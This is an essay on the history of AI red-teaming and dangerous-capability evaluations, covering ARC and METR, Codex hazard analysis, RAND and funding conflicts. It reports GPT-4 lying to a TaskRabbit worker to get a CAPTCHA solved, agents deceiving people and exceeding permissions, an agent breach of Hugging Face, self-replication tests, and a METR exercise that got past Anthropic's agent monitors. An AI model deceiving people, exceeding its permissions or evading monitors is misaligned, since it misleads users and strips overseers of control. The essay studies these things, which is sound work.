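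Military and intelligence agencies kept a broader meaning of "red-teaming". After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA created a unit called Red Cell, and a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. Israeli intelligence had formed a similar unit after the 1973 war, before which its analysts had wrongly agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. These groups challenged plans and beliefs rather than trying to break into systems.

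Two papers with many EA-linked authors then urged AI developers to set up red teams. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which grew out of an Oxford workshop and had 26 authors, recommended extensive red-teaming as one of several lessons from computer security. Its lead authors were Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded. Other authors worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the security company Endgame, neither of which came out of EA.

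*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers run red-team exercises and share what they learned. Brundage, by then at OpenAI, led this paper too. Its 59 authors included Beth Barnes, who later founded METR; Jade Leung, later chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute; the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf; and researchers at Google and Intel.

The 2020 paper defined red-teaming as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and OpenAI used that definition when it described its tests of GPT-4. President Biden's order on AI defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" (quoted in Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). The match is too close to be chance, so the order's drafters probably took the wording from the paper, perhaps through OpenAI. If so, a group with many EA ties helped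 define red-teaming for the US government.

People with no ties to effective altruism were also red-teaming AI systems. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. Majumdar and colleagues think that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI had heard of red-teaming except people from the military or computer security. That is probably too strong, because by then Anthropic had released a set of 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers had made on its models, and DeepMind had used one language model to attack another. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading chatbots at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

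### Five points of comparison

Red-teaming and evals can be compared on what testers are trying to find out, how they draw out a system's behaviour, whether they use a score or baseline, whether a result triggers a decision, and who does the testing.

A security red team tests whether an attacker can break a system, while a dangerous-capability evaluator tests what the system could do to everyone else. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes a similar distinction between security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Khlaaf complained that AI researchers had borrowed techniques from both fields, including red-teaming, and lost the context in which those techniques work. The Cold War exercises fit this contrast badly, though, because playing the Soviet Union meant asking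 what an opponent could do. In that respect, evals resemble those war games more than they resemble security red-teaming.

Both kinds of tester push a model hard, but red-teamers try to make it fail at its job, while evaluators try to help it succeed at a task. A red-teamer might get a customer-service chatbot to insult a customer. An evaluator might get a model to set up a server, and may write it better tools for doing so. The red-teamer can also stop once one attempt works, while the evaluator wants to know the most the model can do.

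Red teams usually deliver a list of weaknesses rather than a score. Feffer and colleagues looked at six AI red-teaming exercises, mostly by companies, and found no common standard for reporting them. The organisers of only three published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. Counting successful attacks would not have helped much, because some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce.

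When a red team finds a fault, the organisation normally fixes it if it thinks the fault is worth fixing. Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations need not deal with every risk a red team identifies. Safety engineers, by contrast, often decide in advance what level of risk should stop a project.

Red-teaming and evals differ least in who does the work. Companies have used their own staff, outside experts, crowdworkers and other language models as red teams. Dangerous-capability evaluators also work inside and outside companies. METR is unusual mainly because it tests models without pay. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments going back to March 2023, most of them in partnership with a developer. METR tested two DeepSeek models without the company's involvement after they were released, which a hired security firm would have had little reason to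 do.

### The case that evals are red-teaming renamed

Burden, the Cambridge researcher who suggested "red-teamed risk assessment" as a plainer name for evals, makes much of this case. (An EA fund and DARPA both paid for Burden's work, so it would be hard to blame the argument on either side's money.)

The case that evals were renamed red-teaming begins with terminology. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) test of GPT-4 as part of "our expert red teaming efforts". But OpenAI used that term for nearly everything that more than 50 outside experts did, in fields from law to nuclear risk. In footnotes, OpenAI said it used the term somewhat differently from people in computer security and was looking for clearer language, on Khlaaf's advice. Elsewhere, the report calls ARC's test a "preliminary model evaluation".

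The methods also look alike. ARC had GPT-4 attempt a phishing attack, which means tricking someone into giving away information, and security red teams have sent fake emails for years. But security teams do this to learn whether a company's employees will fall for the email, while ARC wanted to learn whether the model could write and run such an attack.

Burden's most damaging point is that evals, like red-teaming, prove little when they find nothing. Burden also thinks evaluators test whether a model could behave badly, and so learn little about how it usually will. Evaluators accept the first point, which is why they stress elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities. They reply to the second that some dangers are worth knowing about even if the model would rarely cause them.

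Finally, Burden compares fixing what a red team finds to whack-a-mole. The company trains the model to stop doing whatever the testers found, but the training may change the model in other ways, so the testers have to start again. The comparison fits jailbreaks well but dangerous abilities less well, because a company can't easily remove a model's skill at running servers without making it a worse programmer. It has to decide instead whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

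### The case that evals were new

People who think evals were new can point out that evaluators measure an ability, while red-teamers look for faults. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, lists "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among its eight lessons. But this argument separates evals from red-teaming only by likening them to benchmarks, which are older than both EA and METR.

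People who think evals were new can also point to thresholds, such as a company's promise to hold back a model that passes a certain test. But since 1969 the US military has published standards for judging whether a system's risks are acceptable, and the current version has a grid of risk levels with a decision attached to each.

Evaluators worried about a model that acts without a human attacker behind it, a danger that had some precedents. OpenAI noted that the idea of self-replicating software goes back at least to the Morris worm of 1988, which spread across the early internet. The worm could only follow its author's instructions, though, whereas ARC was asking whether a model could make its own plan, earn money and deal with unforeseen problems. DeepMind researchers had come closer in 2017, with simple simulated worlds in which a program might behave differently when its supervisor was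 absent. Those programs moved around a small grid and had no access to real computers.

The remaining, more modest claim is that evaluators combined existing features in a new way and applied them to general-purpose models. Four cases from 2022 to 2025 show how far they did so.

### Codex: a military standard applied to a code model

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, July 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, a model that writes computer code. Hazard analysis is a standard method in fields such as aviation, where engineers list what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

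Engineers normally know roughly what their system can do before they begin. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team first tested its abilities. They gave it increasingly difficult programming requests and judged the results against what human programmers can do. Codex did well when a program had to keep track of two or three related quantities, but struggled with four or more. It failed at programs that do several things at once, and it could not design a whole system, such as software for an aircraft.

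The team used these results to estimate the probability of each hazard, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor). Each of the 20 combinations had a decision attached:

| Severity and probability | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Stop and fix the problem immediately |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Senior managers decide whether to accept the risk |
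| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management review |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

The team rated the risk that Codex would help someone build a weapons system at 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow tasks. That rating was acceptable after review. If a later model had raised the likelihood to "occasional", the rating would have become 1C, which required stopping. Biased code started at 2B, which also required stopping, but the team expected safeguards to lower it to 2C, which managers could choose to accept.

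Khlaaf and colleagues listed red-teaming in this scheme as one way to check that the safeguards against bias and faulty code worked. For the weapons hazard, they instead listed continuous evaluation of the model's capabilities. So at least some people at OpenAI treated evaluation and red-teaming as separate activities in July 2022, a month before the company began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that evals were simply red-teaming renamed.

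Khlaaf and colleagues had already combined a capability test with a stop rule, which also makes it harder to credit the AI safety community with pairing the two. They based their probability scale on MIL-STD-882E, a Pentagon safety standard, but wrote new severity categories because they thought the standard ones did not cover the new kinds of harm a language model could cause, such as radicalising someone. The scheme had large gaps. An expert had to judge Codex's output by hand, the probabilities were educated guesses, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

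The ratings for Codex went out of date quickly. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers, and models were finding serious flaws in widely used software. The argument that a model is unlikely to help with a complex system because it can write only one function at a time no longer holds.

### GPT-4: an evaluation inside a red-teaming exercise

ARC's evaluation team connected early versions of GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The team asked whether this agent, if it had a little money and ran on a rented computer, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

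The team broke this into smaller tasks, such as setting up another language model on a new server, making a sensible plan and hiding its traces. In the best-known task, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

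Newspapers presented this as a model deciding on its own to hire a person and lie. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the tester had suggested and arranged much of it. That involvement would be a serious flaw in a test of full autonomy, but it makes more sense as elicitation, since the tester helped the model past the steps it could not manage in order to see how it handled the others. GPT-4 still came up with the lie itself, although the tester had first prompted it to reason aloud.

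ARC concluded that the versions it tested could not replicate on their own. OpenAI reported the result as preliminary because ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model or test the final version, which had a longer memory and solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that both steps were needed for a reliable judgement about the released model, but released it without them. No published threshold connected the test result to the decision to release. ARC also gave no overall score or comparison with people. By these measures, the most famous early eval was less developed than OpenAI's own analysis of Codex, although the question it addressed was original.

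The same team soon made its method more systematic. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) named the danger "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent could get resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. They tested four agents on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which divides replication into 20 groups of tasks. In 15 of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of success within ten tries. The 2023 result is now useful mainly as a baseline for measuring progress.

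### RAND: a red team with a control group

In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, subtitled "Results of a Red-Team Study". Small groups of researchers played people planning a biological attack. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use a language model. The study was recognisably the same kind of exercise as those in which RAND had played the Soviet Union during the Cold War, except that it had a control group.

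RAND's main experiment had 12 groups of three people. It gave each of four scenarios to three groups, one with only the internet and two that also had a language model, a different one for each group. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the work over seven weeks. Experts then scored how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the plans made with a model and those made without one.

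RAND's control group allowed it to test experimentally whether a model gave people more help than a web search. A conventional red team might have reported that a model gave alarming answers without checking whether the same facts were easy to find online. OpenAI's testers had already made a rougher comparison for GPT-4 by putting some questions about weapons to both the model and ordinary search engines. They found that the model saved time, in some cases several hours.

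RAND's experiment had only four groups in each condition, so comparing two conditions would reliably detect only a very large effect, of more than two standard deviations by a rough calculation. RAND could therefore say that the models of 2023 had not made a dramatic difference, but could not rule out a moderate one. The experiment also measured only how well people plan on paper, not how well they do the laboratory work a real attack would need.

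Later models did better in comparable tests. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 the following month, people with the model averaged 63% on a planning task, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. RAND's finding was reasonable for the models it tested, but it is not evidence that later models don't help.

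### METR's time horizon: a benchmark measured in human hours

In March 2025 Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The tasks took people from a few seconds to several hours, and the team used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling about 2,500 hours. They then ran 13 models on the same tasks.

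A model usually does well on tasks that people finish quickly and worse on long ones. METR fitted a curve to this pattern, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. If a model has a horizon of 50 minutes and β is 1, it would complete about 80% of the tasks that take a person 12.5 minutes and 20% of those that take 200 minutes.

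The horizon was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

This is not red-teaming in any of its older senses. METR had no adversary to play and no system to break into, and most of the tasks were harmless. Its method was close to item response theory, which psychologists use to fit a curve like this one to people's results and find the level of difficulty at which a person can usually succeed. Burden had recommended item response theory as promising for AI but saw a problem, because psychologists judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, and there is no stable population of AI models to use in the same way. METR instead measured difficulty by how long a task takes people.

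That also makes the result depend less on the mix of easy and hard tasks than an average score does. A weakness of the measure is that a task can take a person a long time for reasons that don't make it harder for a model, such as the amount of typing.

These estimates also went out of date quickly. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at more than two hours in August 2025. By late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress had been somewhat faster than the seven-month trend, which would have put the horizon at six or seven hours by then. Most of the original tasks were too short to tell the best models apart.

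### How people use the words now

The term "red-teaming" became broader as companies and governments adopted it. In early 2024 the policy think tank IAPS asked NIST to distinguish between types of AI red-teaming, because practitioners used the term for many different ways of checking a system. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could become "security theater" if companies offered it as the answer to every safety concern.

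Some critics want to restore the older meaning of red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teams focus too much on faults in finished models. They want red teams to question a project at every stage, starting with whether it needs AI at all. This approach is closer to what the Army taught at Fort Leavenworth than to anything ARC did.

In practice, red-teaming has become more like benchmarking. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. One well-known dataset has 500 prompts. A tester runs the whole set and reports the attack success rate, the share of prompts that provoked a harmful answer. Interviewees understood the work differently depending on their training, and some treated red-teaming as open-ended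 exploration while others treated it as sorting answers into categories. A fixed test with a score can now be called red-teaming, so part of the old contrast with evals has disappeared.

Evaluators, meanwhile, have been asked for better experiments. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-team exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely say what a determined person could have done without the model. They propose that every study of misuse should test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The result would be a ratio:

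uplift = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

Dividing Anthropic's 63% by its 25% gives an uplift of about 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing studies with at least a 95% chance of detecting a worrying effect, such as an uplift of 5, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If people score zero without the model and succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. A ratio can mislead when reported without the underlying scores, since a rise from 1% to 5% and one from 20% to 100% both give an uplift of 5.

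METR uses both terms, for different work. It calls its tests of what models can do "evaluations". It used "red-teaming" for a three-week exercise in 2026 in which a staff member looked for ways around the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. This is the security meaning of the word, in which someone tries to get past a defence and lists the new weaknesses they find.

Micah Zenko, who wrote a history of red-teaming, sees a problem with both practices. He told IEEE Spectrum that red teams exist to find weaknesses so that someone can fix them, and that if the system keeps changing, "we're just chasing the past". The results of all four cases above were out of date within about two years.

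### Which features were inherited

| Case | Question | Elicitation | Score or baseline | Threshold | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical security red team | Can an attacker get in? | Testers try to make defences fail | List of weaknesses | Rarely | Staff or a hired firm |
| Codex, 2022 | What can it do, and what harm could follow? | Harder and harder requests | Expert judgement against human programmers | Yes | The developer |
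| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Could it copy itself and get resources? | Tools and human help, but no fine-tuning | No overall score | None published | Outside nonprofit |
| RAND, 2024 | Does a model help people plan an attack? | Up to 80 hours of use per person | Nine-point scale and control groups | None | Think tank |
| Time horizon, 2025 | How long a task can it complete? | Software that lets the model act | Human working time | None | Outside nonprofit |

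Evaluators learned from red-teaming to imagine an adversary, persist in their attacks and use outsiders. They took average scores from benchmarks and control groups from experimental science. Of the four cases, only Codex had a threshold tied to a decision. Authors working for a company took that threshold from military safety engineering. Developers later based whole safety policies on such thresholds.

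Two features have a better claim to be new. One is testing a general-purpose model as a possible independent actor, with real tools and as much help as the tester can give it. The other is using human working time as a common scale for very different tasks. Both came from the team at ARC and METR, whose early money came mostly from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Neither required a new theory of testing. Someone at a security company could have asked whether a model could rent a server and copy itself there, but the people who did ask had worried about this for years.

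## What difference the funding and the people made

Judging how much the early donors and evaluators mattered requires guessing what would have happened without them. Testing might have begun later or focused on other dangers, and testers with fewer friends at the AI companies might have reported different results.

### How much sooner testing began

Several funders outside effective altruism (EA), including DARPA, IARPA, Google and Schmidt Futures, were paying for related work before 2023. OpenAI was also testing its own models. As far as the public record shows, none of these organizations had offered to pay outsiders to test whether a general-purpose model could survive on its own.

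Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the first large grant to ARC Evals in April 2023, the same month that Britain set aside £100 million for its AI taskforce. A US Commerce Department agency was also asking the public how to hold AI developers to account, and METR lists a reply that ARC Evals sent in June. If Tallinn and FLI had turned the team down, it might well have found a government sponsor within a year.

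The people would have been harder to replace than the funding. Even Britain's well-funded taskforce went to ARC Evals for help that September. Testing GPT-4 before its release also required access that OpenAI had no duty to give. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran ARC Evals and its parent organisation, had both worked at OpenAI, which probably helped. METR later said that companies' willingness to share access and information limited outside testing more than its own capacity did. A richer team without those contacts might have had to wait for the public release. The first outside test may therefore have been possible because of ties that critics now call a conflict of interest.

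Without effective altruist funding and staff, AI evaluations would probably have been delayed by different amounts for different dangers. The delay would probably have been short for hacking, since Google and Microsoft already had AI red teams and universities had run hacking contests for years. Anthropic could hire the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for its early biological tests, and only a government could test for nuclear secrets.

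The best comparison for self-copying tests is RepliBench, which the British institute released two years after the taskforce began. Its designers could learn from ARC's earlier tasks and might have needed longer without them. Google DeepMind published dangerous-capability tests in 2024, but two of the researchers had come from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so their work is weak evidence of what would have happened without the movement. Two years seems a fair guess for how much later self-copying tests would have appeared without it, though one or three would also be plausible.

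No one would have missed an emergency because of a delay of that length, since the agents ARC's team tested in 2023 managed only the easiest tasks. But by the time RepliBench appeared, the best model could manage most kinds of task in it, given several tries. Evaluators who started then would have had no earlier results to show how fast the ability had grown, and they would have been learning to build such tests while models were already passing them.

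### Which dangers testers looked for

The priorities of the early evaluators are now close to those of a leading company. According to The Decoder, Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency would be able to block dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. The four areas do not include discrimination, privacy or jobs.

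Critics such as Deborah Raji blame EA money for this sort of list. They have some evidence, since Open Philanthropy's $25 million round of benchmark grants excluded tests of fairness, values and ethics. But EA money could have crowded out other tests only if the tests it funded competed with them for something scarce. Tallinn probably wouldn't have spent the ARC Evals grant on an audit of hiring software instead. Academic research doesn't seem to have been crowded out either, because *Whose Safety?* found that catastrophic risks hardly appeared in the papers it examined.

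Crowding out is more plausible in government, where a minister has limited time and a small institute can't test for everything. A $10 million American centre that spends its year on hacking and chemical weapons has little left for privacy. But the Trump administration chose that security focus, and it was unsympathetic to effective altruism. According to Infobae, Trump adviser David Sacks publicly questioned METR's independence. Officials who distrusted METR still wanted tests for weapons and hacking, which suggests that those tests did not depend on EA's influence.

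That reply only partly helps EA's defenders. Privacy and bias can get less attention because security agencies and existential-risk donors both prefer other subjects, and someone whom a faulty program rejects for a job is harmed whichever group had more influence. AI's effect on jobs is a partial exception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a survey and economic modelling of how far AI has automated software engineering and AI research, which even economists with no interest in extinction could use.

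The movement most clearly influenced work on loss of control. METR began with the question of whether a model could escape its developer, and European and British officials now fund work on that question. By 2026 this danger was no longer hypothetical. METR's president, Chris Painter, described in written testimony to the US Senate that September how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier in the year, METR had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. The early testers were therefore right to look for disobedient agents, but there was still little evidence that models plot to take over.

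### Promises that depended on tests

Groups close to the movement also influenced what companies promised to do with test results. On 26 September 2023 ARC Evals set out the components of a "responsible scaling policy". *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) explained such policies as conditional red lines. A company names a dangerous ability, chooses tests that would reveal it, and says in advance what security or safeguards it will need once a model passes them.

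Suppose a company promises to keep its model weights safe from criminal gangs before it trains any model that can guide a beginner through making a virus. The company carries on unless tests show that its model can do this, in which case it must improve its security first or stop. This kind of promise appealed to people with very different forecasts because they didn't have to agree beforehand about when the danger would arrive. It also made the tests much more important, because a weak test would let the company carry on by mistake.

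Anthropic calls its own policy, also from September 2023, the first of its kind. METR says that it prototyped the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. Both claims can be true, since an evaluator can develop a template that a company then adopts. OpenAI's hazard analysis of its Codex model had already combined a capability test with a stop rule in 2022. ARC Evals and Anthropic made this kind of internal procedure a public commitment.

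By February 2025, METR had listed published policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had committed to such a plan before the AI summit in Paris. Most of the eight companies on METR's list had few ties to effective altruism, so this is probably the furthest the early evaluators' ideas spread. Governments had also wanted such plans and would probably have got something similar without ARC Evals, though perhaps with vaguer links between tests and safeguards.

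A company can rewrite its own commitments. In the autumn of 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin wrote that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk, and that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models it uses internally. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model. Those are evidence that the company will sometimes give something up, but they don't restore the commitment to slow down or stop.

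By then, Amodei's proposals relied less on one company holding back alone. In his June essay, he asked for legal powers, and in another in September he asked the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic still publishes reports comparing its models with its thresholds, and outsiders review some of them. Its testing and reporting have therefore lasted better than its commitment to stop. The reviewers' independence now matters more, because a critical review is one of the few things that can still embarrass the company into acting.

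### The proposal to embed METR

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and urged other leading companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety rules, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei named METR as an example of such an evaluator and compared the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks.

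Infobae reported that METR's staff included former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that several of its main funders had links to effective altruism, and that AI companies gave it free access to their models. It also listed large foundations such as Pew and Packard among the donors. METR's own pages and its staff's careers support this description. Infobae added that there was no evidence that METR acted on Anthropic's instructions.

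Two days after the essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass made a much stronger accusation in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. Bass (2026) argued that METR could not hurt Anthropic without endangering its own funding. Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, and by Bass's account their value had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. The same foundation paid for much of AI safety, so Bass reasoned that if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail too. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

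### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

The shares exist, but their value is uncertain. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May 2026, that would be worth at most $7.7 billion, and Bass's figure matches this maximum.

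Bass also wrote that the stake made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reported $10.1 billion in assets, but it grouped private investments together and so did not name Anthropic. If everything else kept its value, a $7.7 billion stake would now be slightly less than half of the portfolio, which is still a very large share for one company. The figure would be between 43% and 45%, depending on whether the filing already included the shares at their earlier price.

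Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. He is correct that Good Ventures is a separate legal body, but this does little to weaken Bass's argument, because Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner and a richer foundation can pay for more of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Moskovitz said that the shares were all in the foundation and brought no personal benefit, but Bass's complaint was about the people who receive the grants.

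Bass's argument does not hold for METR itself. METR's named donors do not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, and METR says that the 2022 grants to its parent organisation, ARC, funded no evaluation work. METR also takes no cash from AI companies, so it is not on Anthropic's payroll in the ordinary sense.

The argument fits some other evaluators better. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which investigated the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such money, which Stan put at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. Epoch AI also gets nearly all its recorded donations from Coefficient Giving. A sceptic might worry that such groups will be too harsh when they test OpenAI, because their funder owns part of a competitor.

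Bass also overlooked a more direct connection between METR's funders and Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor, with Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn later paid for much of ARC Evals' early growth, and Schmidt Sciences is one of METR's current donors. If Tallinn and Schmidt kept their shares, two of METR's backers have a stake in Anthropic's success. METR doesn't publish how much each donor gives, so outsiders can't tell how much of its budget comes from these two sources.

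Even heavy dependence would not be enough to predict which way METR's findings would lean. Bass argued that METR must protect Anthropic, but also that frightening claims about AI make Anthropic's models look powerful and attract money. A reassuring report and an alarming one would both fit this theory, so it can't be tested by reading the reports.

### Friends, free tokens and access

On 16 September, the newsletter writer SE Gyges made a more careful attack in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). It began with METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

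This charge rests on METR's own words, and it doesn't require a secret plan, because a reviewer may soften a sentence when a friend wrote the document under review, without thinking about money. The same community supplied many of the people who knew how to run the tests, so a rule that excluded everyone with friends at a leading company would have left very few evaluators in 2023. Such a rule would be easier to follow now that METR hires economists and bank security staff.

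Gyges also thought METR was too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic later gave six METR staff employee-level access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can review a risk report or test a monitoring system, but six people can't watch a whole company, and watching a whole company is roughly what a bank supervisor's team tries to do.

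Gyges argued that free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, are worth money, and guessed that METR's were worth millions of dollars. METR confirms that it uses significant amounts of free tokens but doesn't give their value, so the guess is plausible but unproven. Gyges also said that METR had received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded, probably on the understanding that METR would get the money, but admitted being unable to prove that understanding. None of Open Philanthropy's recorded gifts to RAND named METR or model testing as the purpose.

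Gyges's last objection was that METR has no legal power and Anthropic can dismiss it. Anthropic's terms, published a month later, addressed only part of this, since METR's access is still voluntary. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought much more control over what reviewers could publish, so the negotiations seem to have reduced that control.

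Some time before the dispute, METR had said that nobody should think of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It described that work as informal pilots and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. This makes it hard to accuse METR of always having posed as a regulator, though it could have repeated this disclaimer more prominently when Amodei brought up bank supervisors.

### The rules on conflicts of interest

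METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. According to Protos, METR states in its policy that it has never accepted payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It also refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies. These rules deal well with payments from the companies, but less well with donors who own shares and with friendships, which METR discloses but can't remove.

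Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, at least as far as direct payments go. Its operational independence is less clear, because six of its staff now use Anthropic's hardware and offices, and much of its research uses free tokens from the companies it studies. Some operational dependence is unavoidable for anyone who tests unreleased models.

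Commercial evaluators would have other conflicts of interest. An ordinary consultancy is paid by the company that hires it and hopes to be hired again, so it has a reason to please the client. METR gave up that income and so came to rely on philanthropists, many of whom know one another. A tax-funded inspector would avoid both problems but could face political pressure, as staff at the American testing centre did in 2026.

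### What a bent result would look like

One way to detect bias is to compare how METR treats Anthropic with how it treats a competitor. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies. This is some evidence against strong favoritism toward Anthropic, but two exercises can't rule out a small bias, especially when the systems differ.

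A second way is to have an unconnected team repeat the test. If the British institute regularly found dangers in Claude that METR had missed, but the two agreed about other companies' models, that would be a serious sign of bias. A third way is to compare drafts from before and after the company commented, to see whether the conclusions became milder.

METR has admitted to a modest version of this last problem. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, explains that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option", which would have let a company leave without publicity. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed from the report without any note to readers. METR sent the companies a draft a week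 before publication, but for their information and not for approval.

This is the clearest public evidence that METR's ties affected what it published. But those ties were with four competing companies and came from METR's need for access. Evaluators with no link to effective altruism would need the same access and might make the same concessions. The British institute also depends on companies' goodwill to see models before release.

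### What METR found at Anthropic

In the March exercise, the METR researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find the same trick very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Still, a report of these failures seems unlikely to serve as an advertisement for Anthropic.

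In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk from automated research, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their work. A hostile expert might have made the same criticisms, and METR published them four months before Amodei named it as a suitable evaluator.

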